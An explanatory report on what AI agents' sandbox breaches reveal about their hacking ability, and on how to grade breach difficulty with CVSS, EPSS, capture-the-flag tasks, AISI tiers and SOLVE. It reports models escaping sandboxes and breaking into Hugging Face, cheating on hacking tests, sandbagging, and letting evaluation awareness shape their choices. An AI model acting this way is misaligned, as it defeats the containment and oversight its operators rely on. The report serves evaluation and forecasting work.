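# What a sandbox breach shows about an AI agent's ability, and how to grade its difficulty

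## What a breach can show about an AI agent's ability

A sandbox is a computing environment that keeps a program from reaching anything outside it, such as other files on the machine, other machines or the internet. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust. AI developers now use them for agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and using other software. A breach occurs whenever an agent crosses the sandbox's boundary, whether or not anyone told it to try.

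People often cite breaches as evidence of how capable AI has become. The question of what they prove became more pressing in July 2026, when models under test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Breaches vary widely in difficulty. An agent may have exploited a setting that an administrator left open by mistake, used a publicly known flaw, or found a previously unreported one in widely used software. To learn something from a breach, a forecaster has to know which of these happened and how many tries it took.

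### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

NIST, the US standards agency, describes a sandbox in its security glossary as "a restricted, controlled execution environment" in which software can use only authorised resources. Sandboxes for agents are usually containers or virtual machines, which differ in what they share with the host computer.

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that manages other programs' access to memory, files and network connections. A container is a group of ordinary processes that run under the host computer's own kernel, and the kernel gives them a filtered view of the machine. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and runs its own operating system with its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor controls that kernel's access to the real hardware.

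Lecture notes from Rutgers University rate a container's security boundary as moderate and a virtual machine's as strong. A bug in the shared kernel or a carelessly granted privilege can let one container affect the rest of the host, whereas a program that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The notes advise against running hostile code in a container without further layers of protection.

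Containers are popular because they start quickly and use little memory. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest cloud providers typically rely on stronger isolation, such as lightweight virtual machines, while much open-source agent software runs in standard containers. Many systems, including the one Marchand and colleagues used for their tests, put containers inside virtual machines, so an agent that "escaped its sandbox" may have left a container but still be inside a virtual machine.

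Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of an agent into how likely it is to go wrong and how much harm it could then do. The purpose of a sandbox is to limit that harm. An alternative is to have a person approve each action, but Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention to each one the more they saw.

An agent in a sandbox has an advantage over an ordinary intruder. A hacker on the internet must first find a way to run code on the target machine, but, as Marchand and colleagues point out, the agent can already run code as part of its job. A useful sandbox also needs some openings, for instance to let the agent install software packages, and an administrator can misconfigure any of them.

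### Three kinds of breach

A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a boundary open even though the software works as designed, such as a container with more privileges than it needs or a default password that was never changed. The agent has to notice the opening and know how to use it. Security references often count misconfigurations as vulnerabilities, but when judging ability it helps to separate them from software flaws, because the agent doesn't have to find a flaw in any program.

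A vulnerability, in the narrower sense used here, is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. Publicly known flaws get entries in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which began in 1999 and held more than 327,000 entries by April 2026. Security people call the entries CVEs and commonly rate their severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An agent can use a public CVE to breach a sandbox if the operator has not yet patched the affected program. The agent has to recognise the vulnerable version, match it to the published flaw and get an attack to work. For some flaws, other people have also published working attack code, which leaves the agent much less to do.

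A new vulnerability, or zero-day, is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when someone exploits it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry similarly describes an attack that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability. According to *zero-day (computer)*, a definition from the technology publisher TechTarget, the flaw becomes an "n-day" or "one-day" once it is public. So the label depends on what people knew on a certain date. Publication removes only the work of finding the flaw, since the code stays the same. A zero-day can also be easy to find, because a program that few people have examined may contain unreported flaws that a competent reviewer would spot in an afternoon.

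Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit, which is a working way of using it, are separate skills. A researcher may know that a certain input crashes a program but be unable to turn the crash into control of it, while another may build the exploit from a description of a flaw they couldn't have found alone. In a side experiment, Marchand and colleagues told the agent which weakness its sandbox contained, so the experiment mainly tested exploitation. A breach through a public CVE is also evidence about exploitation, but weak evidence if the agent had someone else's attack code to copy. A breach through a new vulnerability is evidence about both skills, provided that nobody gave the agent a hint.

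### Capability and propensity

A breach requires an attempt as well as the skill to succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the standard distinction between capabilities and propensities in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, and its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. A model that could leave its sandbox but never does has the capability to leave without the propensity.

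Experiments on Anthropic's Claude models show that a model's propensity to breach a sandbox can differ greatly from its ability to do so. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures at deployment, including a description of the sandbox and its rules, cut the rate by up to 96%. Telling a model the rules does not make it worse at hacking, so a drop that large must mostly reflect lower propensity.

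A model's hacking ability and its inclination to leave its sandbox can move in opposite directions from one model to the next. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Anthropic's new model was better than its predecessors at discovering vulnerabilities and less inclined to leave its sandbox. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how often models from different developers cheated in its hacking tests, including by attacking systems outside the task. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not do so more often. If the number of reported breaches doubles in a year, the cause could therefore be better hacking, changes in training, or a larger number of agents at work.

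### A floor and no ceiling

Success at a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but failure is much weaker evidence of what it can't do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, illustrate this with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. In one test, it exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and surrounding program through which a model acts, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The first result had greatly understated what the model could do. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), it is now commonly understood that tests establish only a lower bound on capability.

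A breach shows that an agent's ability is at least equal to the difficulty of the hardest step it carried out. Its real ability may be far higher, because agents tend to take the easiest route they find. OpenAI reports that most cases of its models gaming their tasks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. While building their tests, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape paths, in which models ignored the planted weakness and used something left over in the surrounding system. A model able to find new flaws would have little reason to look for one if an easier route were available, so its breach would look much like that of a far weaker model.

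An agent tends to take the easiest route it has noticed, so it may overlook an open setting and do something elaborate instead. The elaborate route still sets a floor on the agent's ability. Placing that floor too high is a more serious mistake. AISI warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the test environment, so its staff read the records of test runs by hand. Until someone has done the same for a breach and established which route the agent took, it is hard to say how much ability the breach required.

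If a sandbox holds, the model may have lacked the ability to break out, but it may also never have tried, or have had too few tries or poor tools. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous skills. Using Anthropic's own documentation, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to let its awareness of being tested shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, and complains that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, concludes that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

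### An example in odds

A little arithmetic shows how much the route matters. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model can find new flaws in sandbox software. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, is simplest in odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the model can find new flaws ÷ chance of the evidence if it cannot)

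A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

In a sandbox with an open setting, the model might get out through that setting with probability 0.9 if it can find new flaws and 0.8 if it cannot, since using the setting doesn't take that skill. The ratio is 1.125, so a breach through the setting raises the odds that the model has the skill from 0.25 to about 0.28, and the probability from 20% to 22%. The forecaster learns almost nothing about the skill, even if the breach is alarming.

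Suppose the model is instead in a sandbox with no open settings and no published flaws. A model with the skill escapes through a new flaw with probability 0.3, and a model without the skill does so with probability 0.01. The table gives the results, including the case where the model doesn't escape this tighter sandbox.

| What happened | Chance if the model can find new flaws | Chance if it cannot | Ratio | 20% becomes |
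|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach through an open setting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| Breach through a new flaw | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 88% |
| The tighter sandbox holds | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 15% |

The 0.01 allows for the chance that a model that cannot find new flaws will seem to have found one, through luck or an error in the investigation. For example, the flaw may already have been described on an obscure web page, or a person may have pointed the agent to the right file. The conclusion depends heavily on this number. If it were 0.05, the ratio would fall from 30 to 6, and the forecaster would be at 60% instead of 88%. Checking whether the flaw was new, and whether the agent found it without help, is therefore worth a good deal of effort.

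When the tighter sandbox holds, the forecaster's probability that the model has the skill falls only from 20% to 15%. The drop is small because, on these numbers, even a model with the skill would stay inside 70% of the time.

### Counting the attempts

The example treats each sandbox as a single trial, but operators can run an agent thousands of times. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

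1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 0.1% chance of escaping the sandbox on each try has about a 10% chance of escaping at least once in 100 tries and a 63% chance in 1,000, even though its skill stays the same.

The same formula explains why short tests can miss a rare ability. In their main experiment, Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times on each task, which is reasonable for measuring common successes. But a model with a 0.1% chance of success per try would fail all five runs 99.5% of the time. Many of their runs cost only around $1, and at that price someone who wanted a breach could make 1,000 tries for about $1,000.

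Real tries are seldom independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can put the chance of a breach too high or too low. If the sandbox has no exit the model can recognise, more tries don't help. If agents can leave notes for one another, later tries build on earlier discoveries and are more likely to succeed. More tries also make a lucky breach more likely, which raises the 0.01 in the example above and makes a breach weaker evidence of ability.

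An account of a breach should state the attempt budget, meaning the number of tries, agents and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used before the success. An agent that gets out on its first try can probably do so fairly reliably. One success in a thousand tries is what we would expect from an agent with about a 0.1% chance of getting out on each try.

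## What a CVSS score says about difficulty

Most published vulnerabilities have a CVSS score, and CVSS gives more points to flaws that are easier to attack. A high score such as 9.8 therefore often means that the flaw was easy to exploit, not that whoever exploited it did something very hard.

### How the score is built

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams, maintains and publishes the CVSS specifications. The newest version, 4.0, came out in November 2023, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes version 3 as still the most widely used.

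Both versions group their metrics. Base metrics cover the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every installation. Threat metrics, which version 3.1 called temporal metrics, cover things that change over time, such as whether attack code is in circulation. Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score to its own systems, for instance because a firewall already blocks the attack. The software's maker usually publishes only the base metrics, so the number attached to a CVE is nearly always a base score.

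The base score has two parts. Impact is the damage a successful attack does to confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether the attacker can read data, change it or put the system out of action. Exploitability is how easily an attacker can use the flaw. In version 3.1, FIRST defines it through four metrics:

- Attack vector is where the attacker has to be. The values are network (possibly anywhere on the internet), adjacent (the same local network), local (able to run code or open files on the machine, or relying on a user who can) and physical.
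- Attack complexity is low or high, depending on whether success requires conditions beyond the attacker's control.
- Privileges required are the access rights the attacker needs beforehand: none, low (an ordinary user's) or high (an administrator's).
- User interaction records whether another person has to do something first, such as open a file.

Version 3.1 also has a metric called scope, which changes when a flaw in one component damages something under a different security authority. FIRST gives a sandbox as an example of a security authority, so a flaw that lets a program escape its sandbox would normally count as a scope change.

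FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) narrows attack complexity in version 4.0 to defences that the attacker has to get around, such as a randomised memory layout or a secret key. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from the way the system happens to be running. In a race condition, for example, the attack works only if two operations happen in a certain order, and the attacker may need many tries. According to the change list in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, the new version also removes the scope metric, and scorers rate the impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately.

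The only threat metric left in version 4.0 is exploit maturity. Its value is "attacked" if there are reports of attacks or ready-made attack tools, "proof-of-concept" if only demonstration code is public, and "unreported" if there is no sign of either. If nobody sets a value, the calculation uses the worst case, "attacked".

### The exploitability formula

Version 3.1 turns the four metrics into a number by multiplying their weights:

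exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

| Metric | Weights in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.2 for physical, 0.55 for local, 0.62 for adjacent, 0.85 for network |
| Attack complexity | 0.44 for high, 0.77 for low |
| Privileges required | 0.27 for high, 0.62 for low, 0.85 for none (if scope changes, 0.5 for high and 0.68 for low) |
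| User interaction | 0.62 if required, 0.85 if not |

If anyone can attack a flaw in a network service without an account, with low complexity and no user involved, its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, or 3.9, the highest value the formula can produce. If an attacker can use a flaw in an operating system kernel only from an ordinary account on the same machine, again with low complexity and no user involved, its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83, or 1.8. The network flaw scores higher because exploiting it requires less access, so more people could do it.

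Impact comes on top. Confidentiality, integrity and availability each get 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. If scope is unchanged, the formula is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The impact term is 5.87 when all three losses are high. Adding exploitability and rounding up to the next tenth gives 9.8 for the network flaw and 7.8 for the local one. If scope changes, the formula uses a slightly different impact term and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The table shows how changing one property at a time affects the total.

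| Flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no privileges, low complexity, three high losses | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Network, no privileges, high complexity, three high losses | 2.2 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Network, no privileges, low complexity, minor data leak only | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Local, low privileges, low complexity, three high losses | 1.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Local, low privileges, low complexity, three high losses, scope changed | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.8 |

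The base score doesn't rank flaws by how easy they are to attack, because impact raises it so much. The high-complexity network flaw scores 8.1, while a flaw that is as easy to attack as CVSS allows but leaks only a little data scores 5.3. The two local flaws are the most relevant to sandboxes. The attacker needs the same access and faces the same obstacles in both, but the score is a full point higher when the damage reaches beyond the sandbox.

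FIRST based the weights on expert judgments of severity, not on measurements of attackers. Its working group assigned severity levels to real vulnerabilities, and FIRST then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores matched those levels to within half a point. So an exploitability of 3.9 rather than 1.8 doesn't mean that a flaw is measurably twice as easy to exploit. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that critics have complained that the formula lacks an empirical or theoretical justification. Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a table of scores. To build it, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the severity of the groups.

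### What the score leaves out

For a forecaster, the biggest omission in a CVSS score is the work of finding the flaw. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has already found it, and in version 4.0 they must also assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of it. If a researcher spends six months finding a bug and the resulting attack works every time, the attack's complexity is scored as low. A bug that a student found in an afternoon would get the same score if the access needed and the damage were the same.

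CVSS also records little about the skill needed to build the exploit. In version 3.1, an attack that works reliably has low complexity regardless of what the attacker had to know. High complexity reflects some effort, since it applies when the attacker has to prepare for a particular target before expecting success. But the metric has only two values, so a day's preparation and a month's get the same rating. Version 4.0 also explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes.

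Existing attack code can save an agent most of the work, but it barely affects the score. In version 3.1, the temporal metric for exploit code multiplies the base score by 0.91 if no code exists and by 1 if reliable code is widely available. A base score of 9.8 therefore falls only to 9.0 when the attacker has to write all the code. The metric also runs opposite to a difficulty scale, because published code raises the score while making the attack easier.

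A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product, so a misconfiguration, such as a setting that one operator left open, usually has no entry and therefore no CVSS score. Anyone who ranked a set of breaches by CVSS would have to leave out some of the easiest for this reason. Some cases are borderline. Under the version 4.0 guidance, for example, scorers should treat default passwords that nobody changed much like passwords built into the software. If a product flaw can be exploited only under a particular configuration, scorers assume that configuration as long as it is reasonable, and the base score doesn't reflect how rare it is.

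### How far scorers disagree

Even as a measure of severity, a CVSS score depends on who assigns it. Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users each score four weaknesses from a set of eight, using version 3.1. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% chose network as the attack vector and 30% chose local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% chose network. Choosing local instead of network lowers the exploitability sub-score by 35% if the other metrics stay the same.

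Participants had even more trouble with scope. On each of five flaws, roughly 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed", and the agreement coefficient was at most 0.08, where 1 means everyone agreed. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to tossing ten coins. Scope is the metric that should reflect a sandbox escape, so the extra point in the table above may depend on which analyst did the scoring.

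Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original items, and 68% gave a different severity rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Consulting the documentation during scoring helped, but about 30% of the original participants had never read it.

Two of the eight items were closer to poor settings than to flaws. One was a web server that revealed its version number, and the other was a missing option that would have made a certain web attack harder. Ratings varied most for the missing option. Some participants said it wasn't a vulnerability and deserved a zero, and one reported arbitrarily picking the physical attack vector to lower the score. Scoring a misconfiguration by hand is therefore a poor substitute for the missing CVE.

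Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics and flaws that experts had described as contentious, so disagreement over an average flaw is probably smaller, though it is still substantial. They cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people scored mostly randomly chosen flaws under version 2 and 38% of the evaluations differed in severity from the official ones. Wunder and colleagues also excluded the two metrics that matter most for judging difficulty, attack complexity and privileges required, from their main comparison because both depend heavily on context.

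Two organisations can score the same flaw very differently on these metrics. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares the agency's values with those of CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure. For CVE-2017-3211, CERT/CC chose high complexity and low privileges, while NIST chose low complexity and no privileges. Under the formula, CERT/CC's values give an exploitability of 1.6 and NIST's give 3.9, the maximum. Such comparisons will become rarer, since in April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped routinely scoring CVEs that the submitting organisation had already scored. It made the change because submissions had more than tripled in five years.

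### CVSS, EPSS and actual exploitation

If a high CVSS score meant that a flaw was easy to exploit, we might expect attackers to exploit high-scoring flaws more often. Security teams have wanted a better guide to what attackers will do, which led to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also published by FIRST. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. Current versions estimate the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, and the estimates are updated daily.

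EPSS is a statistical model trained on records of past attacks. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a group of more than 170 experts helped shape its third version. The model's inputs include the software's vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, mentions online and the availability of exploit code. The fifth version appeared in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that this version scored 0.633 on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data.

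A direct comparison mostly favours EPSS. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that 38,368 CVEs published between March and December 2025 had 30 days after publication. It then selected the top 5% by each system and counted how many later entered a US government catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. Of the 40 CVEs that entered the catalogue within 180 days, the CVSS list contained 5 and the EPSS list 16, while a random 5% would have contained about 2. For CVEs from the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list contained 4 of 11 and the EPSS list 3.

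Ties explain much of the trouble with CVSS. Of the 1,919 places on its list for 2025, 1,678 went to flaws that scored 9.8, and the researchers had to choose among them by publication date. The network flaw worked out above also scores 9.8, and a great many flaws fit its description. A luckier choice could have raised CVSS from 5 to at most 9 of the 40, still well short of EPSS. In the 2026 data, a different choice among tied flaws could have put either system ahead. These counts are small, and the catalogue records only a fraction of real attacks. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, cites evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month.

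Other comparisons support the same conclusion about CVSS but are less favourable to EPSS. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites a study by Tan and colleagues that found no clear correlation between severity and the EPSS estimate across roughly 132,000 CVSS-scored flaws. Koscinski and colleagues applied four scoring systems to 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024. After they sorted the scores into bands, agreement between any two systems was about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement reflects the scales, since EPSS gives most flaws very low probabilities while CVSS puts most in its upper bands. The scales less easily explain why fewer than 20% of the known exploited flaws had ever had an EPSS estimate above 50% before they entered the government's catalogue. CVSS tended to give these flaws high scores, but it gave high scores to so many others that its top three bands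 held more than half of the 600.

Criminals choose targets for many reasons besides ease, so a poor record at predicting attacks doesn't prove that CVSS misjudges ease. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) removed the choice of target by having AI agents attempt 603 published flaws in small, purpose-built test applications. The agents at least triggered the flaw in 67.8% of cases, and the rate stayed near 68% whatever the CVSS or EPSS band. This is weak evidence that the scores are unrelated to difficulty for an AI, because most of the failures came before any attack began, when the system could not build a working test application. When it could, the agents triggered 96.5% of the flaws, which left almost no variation for any score to predict. *FORGE* also simplified the applications to make exploitation possible and excluded the memory-corruption flaws typical of low-level software. A more informative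 test would compare CVSS scores with separate ratings of difficulty, such as the five levels that Marchand and colleagues use for container escapes.

EPSS is no better as a measure of difficulty, because it estimates how likely attackers are to try to exploit a flaw. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, explains that the estimate covers any attempt, so a failed attack counts. A hard flaw in a popular product could have a high estimate once somebody has published working code, while an easy flaw in a program that only a few AI laboratories use could have an estimate near zero because nobody else has a reason to attack it.

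The estimate can also change greatly while the flaw stays the same. Martinuz and Ceravolo follow one CVE whose estimate rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days. A new vulnerability has no estimate when someone first uses it, because EPSS covers only published CVEs.

### Using the fields to grade a breach

Much of this criticism is unfair to CVSS when it is used for its intended purpose. CMS quotes FIRST's documentation as saying that CVSS is meant to measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". A defender deciding what to patch needs to know how easily an attack could happen and how bad it would be, so it makes sense for ease and harm to both raise the score. It also makes sense to ignore the work of finding a flaw, since anyone can read about it once it is in the catalogue. Most of the users Wunder and colleagues surveyed found the system useful despite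 its faults. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

Someone grading a breach can read the separate metric values, which FIRST requires publishers to give along with the score. In version 4.0, high attack complexity is the most informative value. It means a working attack had to defeat a protection such as memory randomisation. If the agent wrote the attack itself, that is good evidence of skill at building exploits. If the attack requirements metric is set to "present", success may have depended on timing, so the number of tries matters more than usual.

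The privileges a flaw requires mean little unless we know which ones the agent started with. If the operator ran its container with administrator rights, the agent needed no effort to get them. If the agent had to gain those rights first, it completed an extra step that the final flaw's score doesn't include. The attack vector can also mislead. A local flaw gets a low exploitability value because few outsiders can run code on the machine, but an agent in a sandbox already can. The 1.8 in the worked example therefore makes the attack look less accessible than it was to the agent. User interaction also matters, because if a flaw needs another person's help, the agent must obtain that help or wait for it.

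Exploit maturity is useful if the investigator works out its value for the day of the breach. "Proof-of-concept" or "attacked" means the agent may have had code to copy, and the record of its run should show whether it did. "Unreported" makes it more likely that the agent built the exploit itself. An empty field isn't evidence either way, even though the calculation treats it as "attacked". No CVSS field records how the agent learned of the flaw, so the investigator has to compare the date the flaw became public with the log of what the agent read and tried.

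## How hacking contests and AI tests score difficulty

CVSS assumes that a flaw has already been found, but players in a hacking contest have to find it themselves. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), each task hides a secret string, the flag, behind one or more weaknesses, and a team scores by finding and submitting the string. AI testers have adopted the format because a computer can check the answer. A speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that grading takes only a text match, though a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far a model got.

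Organisers can rate a task's difficulty by judging it themselves or by letting people try it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* compares the two approaches and proposes a more structured form of judgement. Irregular sells evaluations to AI developers and ran tests involved in the 2026 incidents.

### Points that fall with each solve

Many contests lower a task's value as more teams solve it, though the formulas vary. In an invented example, every task starts at 500 points and loses 4 for each team that solves it, down to a minimum of 100. A task that 10 teams solve would end up worth 460 points, and one that 90 teams solve would end up worth 140.

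Points of this kind are just another way of writing the number of successful teams, so Irregular left them out of its study of DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian contest. The points also depend on who entered. If 60 teams solved the 460-point task in a contest with stronger players, the same task would be worth 260 points.

Dividing by the number of entrants only partly corrects for this. In DownUnderCTF, 2,073 teams registered and 1,424 solved at least one task. We can't tell from the number of teams that solved a task how many others worked on it and failed, or how many never looked at it.

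### First solve time

First solve time is the time between a task's release and the first team solving it. Contests often give that team extra points or a prize, so strong teams have a reason to hurry.

One contest result can give three different figures for how long a task takes. Suppose a contest opens at noon. Team A starts on a task immediately and solves it at 15:00. Team B spends two hours on other tasks, starts this one at 14:00 and solves it at 14:40. The first solve time, counted from the contest's opening, is 2 hours 40 minutes, although Team B worked on the task for only 40 minutes. If all five of its members worked on it together, they put in 3 hours 20 minutes of labour.

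Irregular lists other distortions. Teams in different time zones sleep at different hours, and the recorded time may include waiting for a program to finish a long calculation. Different contests also attract players of different skill, so times from different contests may not be comparable.

First solve time also depends on the number of teams, because it is the fastest team's time. Suppose each team needs 10 hours on average, and a team that hasn't finished has the same chance of succeeding in the next minute however long it has worked. The fastest of 10 independent teams would then take one hour on average, and the fastest of 100 would take six minutes. Real times can't fall that steeply, since every team needs a while to read the task, but a task will still look easier in a contest with more teams.

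### Cybench

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench*, an AI test that grades difficulty by first solve time. They chose 40 tasks from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024, so that the times rose fairly smoothly from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. They preferred these times to the points organisers assign in advance because the times come from what people actually did.

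Some of the times still needed guesswork. One contest's organisers announced 4 hours 52 minutes after the start that four teams had solved a task called MOTP. Zhang and colleagues recorded 52 minutes, because a second batch of tasks had come out at the four-hour mark and the organisers had labelled MOTP easy. If the task was available from the start, the correct time is more than five times as long. For the contest that supplied 17 of the 40 tasks, the researchers looked only at the eight teams that had solved everything, so the recorded time is too long for any task that another team solved faster.

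They then gave eight models one attempt at each task, with up to 15 rounds of running commands and reading the output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, while 73% of the tasks at or below 11 minutes were solved by at least one model. First solve time was therefore a good guide to which tasks the models of 2024 would fail. When the researchers split the tasks into guided steps, GPT-4o solved one with a first solve time of 52 minutes. That task was MOTP, so its place on the scale depends on the guess about the second batch.

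Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that the best models reached practically 100% on Cybench within about two years. The test no longer separates strong models, and they must now be able to solve nearly all the tasks that took the fastest human teams many hours.

Memorisation may account for part of the rise, because the contest organisers had published the tasks and their solutions. Zhang and colleagues cite a result from another set of contest tasks, where a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Current models' training data runs well past all four Cybench contests. Irregular builds most of its tasks in-house to avoid this problem.

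### Grading by expertise

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its hacking tasks by the kind of person who could do them: a technical non-expert, an apprentice, a practitioner or an expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an apprentice has less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires ten years or more.

The experience a task requires is different from the time it takes. Someone with ten years of practice might finish an expert task in an afternoon, while a beginner might need a week for a task that mostly takes patience. A forecaster could learn from an "expert" grade what background a person would have needed for the breach, but not how much work the agent replaced.

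Models have moved up these levels quickly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models succeeded on apprentice tasks under 9% of the time in 2023 and around 50% of the time in 2025, when a model first completed an expert task. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

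Small gaps between models' scores are weak evidence of a difference in ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. Mythos Preview's own two scores, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than that. Scores also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on the practitioner and expert tasks but 2.5 million on the easier ones.

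Even the expert tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over in many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results for a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

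Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes it hard to tell how much skill the result shows, but succeeding every time is strong evidence that the model can do whatever the range still required after the head start.

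### SOLVE

A contest measures difficulty only for the tasks in it, and no one will hold a contest for every sandbox an agent escapes. Irregular designed SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities and Exploits) to rate a task without asking people to attempt it. A rater who knows the solution answers questions in four areas, and each area gets a score from 0 to 10.

| Area | What the rater judges |
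|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it is open to attack |
| Finding the flaw | How complicated the flaw or chain of flaws is, how many types of flaw it involves, and whether it sits in one function or arises between separate programs |
| Building the exploit | How hard the central logic is, how many techniques it needs, and how much work it takes to deliver the attack |
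| Expert knowledge | How much specialised knowledge, for instance of cryptography, the solver needs |

A formula called a smooth maximum combines the four scores into one that stays close to the highest, so a task with one very hard part counts as very hard even if the rest is trivial. This suits grading breaches, because the hardest step the agent carried out shows the minimum ability it must have.

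Irregular borrowed SOLVE's score bands from CVSS, so readers could easily confuse the two scales. A flaw rated 9.8 in CVSS is often easy to exploit, but a task with that score in SOLVE usually requires top security researchers.

SOLVE also scores a complete task, including what the solver knows at the start. The same flaw scores higher if the solver has no hint, has to defeat extra protections, or begins with fewer privileges. A CVE entry alone can't have a SOLVE score because it doesn't specify any of this. Nobody can rate the search for a new flaw before knowing what the flaw is, but investigators could rate it once they have reconstructed a breach. They would have to guard against hindsight, since a flaw tends to look obvious once it has been explained. The current version also covers only tasks in which the solver can read the code, and it is of little use for rating a breach through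 a setting that was left open.

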